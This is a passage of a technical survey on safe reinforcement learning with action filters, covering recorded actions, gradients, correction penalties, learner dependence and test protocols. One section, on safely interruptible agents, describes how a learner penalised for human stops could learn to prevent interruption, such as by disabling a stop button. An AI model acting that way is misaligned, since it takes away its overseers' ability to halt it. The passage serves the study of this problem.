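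The learner trains with PPO on the task reward alone. The dynamics it faces change whenever the filter changes, which violates the theorem's condition that the filter is fixed. Zhang and colleagues hold the filter constant during each update of the learner. They also trained a new learner with the finished filter to test whether the changing dynamics had done any harm.

The next table compares both versions with a learner trained without the filter's effects. In one task, a point mass moves along a line, and the reward is highest outside the permitted range. In the other, from Safety Gym, a car follows a circle. The figures are averages over three seeds.

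| Training | Point mass, return | Point mass, safe (%) | Car, return | Car, safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and filter together | −220.64 | 100 | 19.20 | 100 |
| New learner behind the finished filter | −221.09 | 99.98 | 18.46 | 100 |
| Learner trained on unfiltered dynamics | −230.45 | 97.52 | 8.96 | 98.44 |

In-loop training more than doubled the return in the car task. In the point-mass task, it closed 89 percent of the gap to the best possible controller's score of −219.37. The two in-loop versions performed about equally well, so the changing filter did little harm here.

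The comparison is still flawed because the filter learns from the actions that the learner tries, so a learner trained without the filter may also end up with a worse one. Zhang and colleagues suspect this, because unsafe proposals fill the filter's training data. A fairer test would train a learner alone and then add the finished filter from the first row. The car result also varied widely without in-loop training, with a standard deviation of 5.21, against 0.71 with it.

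A learned filter can fail without lowering the return. When Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum λ to a quarter in the point-mass task, only 0.01 percent of episodes were safe, but the return rose to −208 because the forbidden region gives higher rewards.

A simulated humanoid with 29 joints was also trained to follow walking commands while keeping every part of its body out of areas that stand for people. Without a filter, it was safe in 80.4 percent of 4,096 episodes, with a return of 2,428. With FAITH, it was safe in 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of that return.

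However, a hand-designed filter added to the unfiltered policy did almost as well. At one setting, 99.71 percent of its episodes were safe, with about 12 unsafe episodes compared with 2 for FAITH, and its return was practically the same. This filter changes the walking command rather than the joint movements. The policy had already trained on following commands, so the corrections probably caused few unfamiliar situations and left little for in-loop training to recover.

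In a harder version, the robot is shoved at the start of each episode. FAITH was safe in 85.5 percent of episodes and the best hand-designed filter in 84.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. FAITH's return was about 30 percent lower, partly because it learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area. In episodes where every method failed, FAITH intruded less deeply into that area on average than the others. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a real humanoid but did not collect statistics.

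### Which action to record

When the filter changes a proposal, the training data can contain either the proposal or the executed action. The right choice depends on the algorithm.

*On-policy* algorithms such as PPO learn only from actions that the current policy chose, and they need the probability it gave each one. They should therefore record the proposal, as FAITH does.

Suppose the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the filter caps them at 6. Each update moves the mean by an amount proportional to (recorded action − mean) × (result − expected result). If the algorithm records proposals, the first factor is +0.5 for a proposal of 10.5 and −0.5 for one of 9.5, and it averages zero, so a small error in the expected result cancels out. If the algorithm records the executed 6, the first factor is −4 every time. Every update then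 moves the mean towards 6 when the expected result is slightly too low, and away from 6 when it is slightly too high, even though no proposal did better than any other.

*Off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning and SAC can learn from actions from any source, so they can train on either the proposed or the executed actions. But the rest of the algorithm has to match that choice. Suppose action A is worth 5, action B is worth 3, and the filter replaces an unsafe action C with B. If Q-learning trains on the proposed actions, it learns that proposing C is worth 3, and it chooses A. If it trains on the executed actions, it never gets data about C, so if its estimate for C starts at 10, it will keep proposing C and getting B.

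Oh and colleagues' proof of convergence assumes that the records contain proposals, so the theorem is consistent with Langlois and Everitt's finding that Q-learning can ignore a correction.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, suggest another solution for Q-learning. The learner searches for the highest-valued action among only the safe ones, both when it acts and when it updates its estimates, so the search never includes C. This also helps because the safe action closest to a proposed action may not be the best safe action, but it requires a search over the safe set at every step.

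For algorithms with a separate critic and policy, there are two consistent combinations.

| | Filter in the environment | Filter in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the records | Proposal | Executed action |
| Next action in the critic's update | Next proposal | Next proposal after filtering |
| How the policy improves | Critic's slope at the proposal | Critic's slope at the executed action, passed back through the filter |

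*SAFTER* (2026) uses the right-hand column with SAC. A common mistake is to train the critic on executed actions and then ask it about unfiltered proposals. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* warns that whenever the filter intervenes, this critic has to judge an action on which it has never trained. In that study, learning stalled in one of ten runs with this mismatch and in none with a critic trained on proposals, a difference that could be chance. (Both versions also had a penalty on corrections.)

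Krasowski and colleagues compared the two kinds of record on a simulated quadrotor, with five algorithms and ten seeds each. Recording the executed action helped when the filter projected unsafe proposals onto the nearest safe action, but hurt when the filter replaced them with a random safe action, especially with PPO. A random replacement is usually further from the proposal, so the policy is less likely to have chosen it. The researchers recommend recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

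### Flat regions and when to differentiate through the filter

Recording the right action does not remove the action aliasing described earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, by Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, analyzes how aliasing affects the two combinations in the table.

If two motors each have a safe limit of 1, the filter changes a proposal of (3, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). It does the same to every other proposal with more than 1 for the first motor and 0.5 for the second. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic gives all these proposals the same value. Its gradient with respect to the first motor's command is therefore zero above the limit, so it cannot guide that command back towards the safe range.

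With the filter in the policy, the critic only has to judge safe actions, and its slope there may be useful. Suppose that at (1, 0.5) the slope is (−2, 3), meaning that lowering the first motor's setting and raising the second's would both help. Passing this slope back through the projection gives (0, 3). The second motor's setting improves, but the first gets no signal, because a small change from its proposed value of 3 would not affect the executed action. The same rule applied to RCL's projection, and Gros and colleagues derive it for projections onto a safe set. At a corner, where (3, 4) becomes (1, 1), neither motor gets a signal.

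Aliasing therefore affects both combinations, but Markgraf and colleagues argue that it does more damage when the filter is part of the policy. A neural critic is never exact, and its errors can leave some slope in a region that should be flat, whereas the missing component of the projection's gradient is exactly zero however accurate the critic is.

Their experiments support this. They used TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose policy outputs a single action rather than a distribution, on four simulated tasks with seven training runs each. Keeping the filter in the environment worked clearly better than differentiating through it for a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task. The two approaches performed similarly on a pendulum. Some runs that differentiated through the filter never converged.

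Adding terms that discourage corrections gives the flat region a slope, and this changed the results. With the better of two such terms, differentiating through the filter matched or beat the alternative on every task. It also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because each update required solving and differentiating an optimisation problem.

For some algorithms, it makes no difference whether the engineer counts the filter as part of the environment or the policy. A2C and similar methods draw their proposals at random and use a critic that estimates the value of states, not actions. The update depends on the probability of the proposal and on the rewards and states that followed, which are the same either way. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two versions make identical updates from the same starting point. Random proposals also help with aliasing, as long as some fall outside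 the flat region.

PPO's main update doesn't need the filter's gradient either, though an added loss term can. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a loss that pulls the proposed actions towards the filtered ones, and backpropagates that loss through the filter.

Changing the filter is another option. In the quadrotor tests by Krasowski and colleagues, replacing unsafe proposals with random safe actions led to higher average rewards than projecting them. Projection puts the system at the edge of the safe set, where the next step often has few safe actions left, and the learner gathers little experience of the interior. Random replacements spread that experience across more of the safe set, though few operators would want random actions on real equipment after training.

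In most cases, an engineer can start with the filter in the environment and record the proposals. Differentiating through the filter is worth trying with an off-policy algorithm if the derivative takes little compute, as it does for SAFTER, whose projection has an explicit formula. It is also more promising when the best correction moves along a safety limit than when the learner needs to back away from the limit. If the filter switches abruptly to a fallback policy, as the rollout-based filter does, small changes in the proposal do not change the executed action, so there is no useful gradient.

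## Penalising corrections and testing what the learner can do without them

A learner that trains with a filter in its environment has little incentive to behave safely by itself, because the filter prevents accidents. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, call a learner *dependent* if it needs the filter to be safe and successful after training. They trained 880 learners on three simulated tasks and tested each with and without the filter.

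In one task, a small spacecraft has to dock with another without approaching too fast. A backup controller takes over if simulation shows that the learner's action would soon make a violation unavoidable. Learners trained with this backup docked in 92 percent of tests when it was in place and 34 percent when it was removed. When the correction used a precomputed safe set instead of simulation, learners docked in 85 percent of tests with it and 83 percent without it, so they depended very little on the correction. Dependence also varied between learners trained in the same way with different random seeds.

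### When dependence matters

A learner's dependence on the correction does no harm if the correction is reliable, takes little compute and is always present. Oh and colleagues' theorem for perfect filters does not require the learner to be safe without the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical to its method. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which represents decision-makers as causal diagrams, points out that ignoring a known override is generally suboptimal.

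Some corrections are slow to compute, though. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, one central filter corrects a team of robots and needs every robot's state and proposed action. Each correction takes 0.3 milliseconds for three robots but 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time between actions. The learned policy takes only 0.6 milliseconds per robot, regardless of team size.

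Corrections can also be imperfect. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes that a filter guarantees safety only under the conditions its designers assumed. Outside those conditions, it keeps changing actions but can't guarantee that they are safe. A learner that depends on the filter is a risk there, because its own proposals may be unsafe just when the filter is unreliable.

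Finally, the correction may not be available after training. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give the example of a correction that relies on heavy online planning, which the deployed machine may lack the computing power to do.

### How a penalty changes the midpoint example

A common way to reduce dependence is to penalise corrections during training. In the midpoint example, the best action is 10, the expert's action is 4, and the equipment carries out x = (p + 4)/2. With a penalty of weight w, the learner minimises

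(x − 10)² + w(p − x)².

The best proposal is p = 4 + 12/(1 + w), which leads to x = 4 + 6/(1 + w).

| w | Proposal | Executed action | Squared error with the correction | Squared error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 13.6 | 8.8 | 1.44 | 12.96 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.5 | 20.25 | 9 |

At w = 1 the penalty has undone the whole gain from in-loop training. The learner proposes 10 and the equipment carries out 7, exactly as after standalone training. At w = 3 the learner is worse than a standalone one both with the correction and without it. Under blending, only the expert's own action avoids a correction, so a heavy penalty trains the learner to copy the expert. (EC-L2O's penalty on prediction error pulls proposals towards the best plan instead, which in this example means towards 10.)

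The penalty weight that reproduces the standalone result is θ/(1 − θ), where θ is the trust parameter. At θ = 0.25, the weight is one third. An engineer who lowers θ should therefore lower the penalty too.

Projections, switches and safety filters are easier to combine with a penalty because they normally leave allowed actions unchanged. If such a correction turns p into x, the learner can propose x directly, get the same result and avoid the penalty. In the earlier example with a cap at 6, even a tiny penalty makes 6 the best proposal, and the penalty there is zero.

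This argument requires a learner that can represent the corrected policy by itself. The learner in the earlier example can propose only one number for all days. On half of the days, the best action is 6 and the filter caps the action at 8. On the other half, the best action is 10. Without a penalty, the learner proposes 10 and has an average squared error of 2. With the penalty at w = 1, it proposes 9 and the error rises to 2.5.

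### Filtering, penalties and safe resets on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested a correction penalty together with two other changes to training:

- **Filtering actions.** The simulator executes the filtered action, while the training data contain the proposal.
- **Penalising corrections.** Each step's reward falls by α times the squared size of the correction.
- **Safe resets.** Before each episode, the software draws a random starting state and checks whether the filter can find a safe plan from it. If not, it draws another.

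The experiments simulated a Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone, which had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. The filter planned 20 steps ahead, at 50 steps per second, and changed the rotor thrusts as little as it could. The learner trained with PPO. Each version had five training seeds, and the tests used 100 safe starting states.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues first tried every combination of the three changes, with α = 1. Filtering nearly eliminated violations of the limits during training, especially with safe resets. Safe resets sped up learning and raised the final return. The penalty made the control smoother, raised the return and reduced violations. All three together gave the highest return and the fewest violations.

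The standard learner needed 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as learners with filtering and safe resets. However, each step took about five times as long to compute with all three changes, so taking fewer steps probably did not save computing time in simulation. Fewer steps would matter more on a real machine, where steps are slow and crashes are expensive.

A second experiment varied the penalty. The standalone learners trained with none of the three changes, and some received a fixed penalty β for each step that violated a limit. The in-loop learners trained with all three. The last column measures how abruptly the control inputs changed with the filter in place.

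| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it | Change in inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Standalone, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| In-loop, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| In-loop, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| In-loop, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| In-loop, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

Raising α from 1 to 10 lowered the return with the filter by only 3.4 points and raised the return without it by almost 180. The higher α therefore seems to protect against losing the filter, but only partly, because every learner violated the limits without it. The return measures only how closely the drone follows the path, so a learner can score well while flying outside its limits. The returns without the filter at α = 10 also had a standard deviation of 50, so some flights went much worse than the average.

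At α = 100 the return fell by 11.7 points from its peak, although in theory penalising a filter's corrections need not lower the return. The drop may occur because PPO tries random variations of each action. The position limits lie slightly inside the path, so the best flight runs along them, where many variations trigger a correction. A heavy penalty then encourages the learner to stay further from the limits.

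The β = 0.1 row weakens the case for in-loop training. With a well-chosen penalty, a standalone learner recovered 10.1 of the 13.9 points between the plain standalone learner and the best in-loop one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discouraging unsafe proposals, which does not require the filter in training. The remaining 3.8 points are small next to standard deviations of about 14. The difference was much clearer during training, when the standalone learner with β = 0.1 violated the limits on 67 percent of steps, compared with about 0.2 percent for the in-loop learners.

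Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie twice around a flat figure of eight in 15 seconds. They trained the learners in simulation and flew each version five times, always with the filter. Out of a maximum return of 375, the plain standalone learner scored 263.5 and the in-loop learner with α = 1 scored 316.1, a gain of 20 percent. But a standalone learner with β = 1 scored 311.7, so the gain over the better baseline was only 1.4 percent. That baseline also had the smoothest control.

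In the docking tests of Hamilton and colleagues, a small fixed penalty for each intervention had mixed results. In the two-dimensional task with the simulated backup, the penalty raised the success rate without the correction from 34 to 46 percent but cut the rate with the correction from 92 to 73 percent. In the three-dimensional version, it raised the success rate from 44 to 92 percent without the correction and from 50 to 89 percent with it, so the penalty apparently helped the learner learn the task itself.

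### Making every intervention end the episode

If the penalty for each correction is small, a learner can accept it repeatedly and keep relying on the correction. SAILR, an algorithm by Wagener and colleagues, prevents this. When the learner proposes an action that is too risky, a backup policy takes over and steers the system to safety, but in the training data the episode ends there with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the learner loses everything it could have earned later and gets no credit for what the backup achieves.

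To decide when to intervene, SAILR estimates Q(s, a), the discounted probability that the system will fail if it takes action a now and follows the backup from then on. It intervenes if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup's action) > η,

where η is a small threshold. Suppose η is 0.03. If the proposal has a risk of 0.07 and the backup's action has a risk of 0.02, the backup takes over. If both have a risk of 0.9, the learner keeps control, because switching to the backup would achieve nothing.

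Wagener and colleagues prove two guarantees for the final policy when it runs *without* the backup. Let P be the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, ε the shortfall left by imperfect training, and γ the weight on the next step's reward. If the risk estimates are never too low, then

- the total reward is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε below the best policy's;
- the probability of failure is at most η/(1 − γ) + ε above the estimate for the backup.

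At γ = 0.99 the highest possible total reward is 100. If P is 0.01, avoiding interventions lowers the total reward by at most 2, apart from ε. A threshold of η = 0.001 may add as much as 0.1 to the probability of failure, so the threshold has to be very small for the safety guarantee to be useful. The first guarantee compares the learner only with policies that also run without the backup. A learner that kept and used the backup might do even better.

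The proof also requires every state to have at least one action that does not trigger an intervention. Otherwise, the best policy in training may collect rewards on the way to a state where the penalty is unavoidable.

An absence of violations in training is poor evidence that a learner can do without its correction. In experiments with the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the runner earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A version of SAILR that predicted the height only one step ahead had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues attribute this to states with no permitted action. Versions that planned several steps ahead stayed safe.

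SAILR suits corrections that switch to a backup. It would be useless with blending, because every proposal that differs from the expert's action would count as an intervention.

A filter also keeps the learner away from dangerous states, so the learner has had no practice in them when the filter is removed. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* addresses this by generating training states in which robots are about to hit an obstacle or each other, so no robot has to enter them. In each state, the method runs a simple goal-seeking controller's action through the filter and trains the policy to copy the result.

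The policy mentioned earlier, which collided in nearly every episode without its filter, had trained without this step. In the same scenes, an alternative method that adds penalties for corrections and for breaking the filter's constraints collided in 44 percent of episodes and reached 11 percent of its goals. It reached few goals even with the filter on, because every route through a crowded scene passes close to something. Policies that trained on the invented states and used only local sensor readings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across several kinds of scene. In the hardest scenes they reached 93 percent of their goals, compared with about 95 percent for the filter itself.

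The copied behaviour did not always prevent collisions. When teams of 16 robots used a policy trained with three, they collided in 7 percent of episodes. In one of 18 flights with real drones, two drones touched because the policy steered them together.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, want interruptions to have no effect on what a learner learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns 0. Because of these interruptions, working outside is worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its operators wanted it to carry boxes.

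Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions during learning do not affect what it eventually learns. It should end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

They prove that a policy optimised for a world with interruptions is generally not safely interruptible. In their proof, a robot can repeat a safe action worth 0.9 each time or alternate between two states for a reward of 1 per step. In the second state, an interruption may force it to take an action worth nothing. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before, so repeating the safe action is worth 1.8 in total and alternating is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions occur at least half the time, alternating is worth at most 1.75, so the optimal policy under interruption always takes the safe action. In-loop training is designed to find this optimal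 policy, so it conflicts with safe interruptibility.

Langlois and Everitt found that Q-learning ignores a correction even when it trains on corrected actions. This is a fault if the correction is permanent, but it is the behaviour Orseau and Armstrong want. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, fails Orseau and Armstrong's test because it updates its estimates with the next action the system takes, even if that action was forced. It passes if the update instead uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy.

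Their proofs for these algorithms assume that the learner still tries every action in every state infinitely often. This requires skipping some interruptions during learning, although skips can become increasingly rare, and a strict safety filter does not allow any.

The three aims lead to different actions in the midpoint example. A learner that exploits the correction proposes 16, and the equipment carries out 10. One that ignores it proposes 10, and the equipment carries out 7. One that avoids every correction proposes 4, which the equipment carries out unchanged. But with a cap at 6, all three aims lead to an action of 6. The aims conflict only when the learner can improve the result by adapting its proposals to the correction or by leaving some situations to the fallback.

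The effect of penalising corrections also depends on who makes them. With an automatic filter, the penalty is usually harmless, because the learner avoids corrections by proposing safer actions. With a person pressing a stop button, a penalty for each stop also rewards anything that prevents the person from pressing it, such as disabling the button, an example given by Orseau and Armstrong. For human interruptions, it is therefore better to keep them from influencing what the learner learns than to train it to avoid them.

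### A test with and without the correction

The basic test compares a learner trained alone with one trained together with the correction, running each with and without the correction. It should be run in a simulator, because some of the uncorrected runs may fail badly.

1. Train both learners with the same network, data, number of steps and effort spent on tuning. Use the same set of at least ten random seeds for both.
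2. Run each learner on the same held-out instances, once with the correction and once without.
3. Repeat all four runs with shifted inputs, such as added sensor noise or data from another season.
4. Repeat the corrected runs with a changed correction, for instance a looser limit, a different expert or a filter with noisy measurements.

It is easy to treat the learners unequally in these comparisons. When Hamilton and colleagues replicated earlier comparisons, they found that some studies gave only the safe learners easier starting states or tuned only the new method. Some also made the unfiltered learners keep training after a crash that no real machine would survive. When they corrected for these differences, almost all of the reported improvements disappeared. The second drone experiment has a similar problem with starting states, because only the in-loop learners had safe resets in training,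 although all the learners started from the same states in the tests.

Tests should also separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of the correction. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removes an override and its penalty together and reports worse control on three tasks, so the result cannot show which of the two mattered. The comparison between S2C and its filtered baselines has a related problem, because most of the baselines trained with safety terms that S2C lacked. If the in-loop learner has a penalty, the test should include an in-loop learner without a penalty and a standalone learner with a comparable penalty.

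Running the same instances with and without the correction also makes it possible to see harm that would be lost in an average. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) runs this comparison on robot policies with a filter that looks ahead in a simulator. In one set of 500 pairs, the filter made 122 unsafe episodes safe and 7 safe episodes unsafe. The study also adds random errors to the object positions that the filter uses, which is a good way to test a changed correction.

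The midpoint example shows why the fourth step is worthwhile. In the table, the standalone proposal has a squared error of 10 and the in-loop proposal has a squared error of 16.

| Condition | Standalone | In-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Correction as in training | 9 | 0 |
| No correction | 0 | 36 |
| θ raised from 0.5 to 0.75 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Expert's action improves from 4 to 8 | 1 | 4 |

Giving the learner more trust or a better expert makes the in-loop pair worse. An operator could easily make either change believing it was an improvement.

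### What to log and how to read it

Each run should record the average cost, the worst case and the intervention rate or, under blending, the average size of the correction. A fourth measure is the cost of the learner's raw proposals, which the uncorrected runs provide for the states that the learner reaches by itself. In the corrected runs, the simulator can also calculate the cost of applying each proposal uncorrected at that step, which indicates how much damage a sudden failure of the correction would do.

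Before looking for faults in the pair, the engineer should check that each learner does best in the condition it trained for. With the correction, the in-loop learner should have the lower average cost on data like the training data. If it does not, its training has probably failed. Without the correction, the standalone learner should do at least as well as the in-loop one, because it trained to work alone.

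Hamilton and colleagues found the opposite in the two-dimensional docking task with the precomputed safe set. In tests without the correction, learners trained with it docked 83 percent of the time, and learners trained without it docked 47 percent of the time. The second group had evidently not finished learning. A comparison like this measures how much the correction speeds up training, which is a different benefit from adapting to the correction.

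If both learners pass this check, other patterns point to particular faults.

| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The standalone learner does well alone but badly with the correction | The correction displaces good actions or leads to unfamiliar states |
| The in-loop learner does well with the correction but its raw proposals are very costly | Dependence |
| The in-loop pair gets worse when the correction becomes looser or the expert improves | The learner has adapted to one particular setting |
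| The in-loop pair has a lower average cost but a higher worst case on shifted inputs | The proposals or their timing suit only the training data |
| Interventions are rare and the cost is close to the expert's alone | The penalty is too heavy, and the learner is copying the expert |
| Interventions are frequent and the in-loop pair is no better than the standalone one | Flat gradients, or a loss that no proposal can avoid |

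For a projection or filter, a small penalty on corrections can help distinguish between the two explanations in the last row. If both interventions and cost fall, the gradients were probably the problem. If only interventions fall, the loss may be unavoidable, and changing the correction is more promising than further training.

The pattern for shifted inputs matches the one in RCL's stress test. In that test, an engineer who skipped the third step would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the worst case.

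An operator who plans to keep the correction permanently may reasonably accept a learner that depends on it. But the learner has then been trained for the correction's particular settings, so the operator needs to repeat the whole test after changing the filter version, the trust parameter or the expert.
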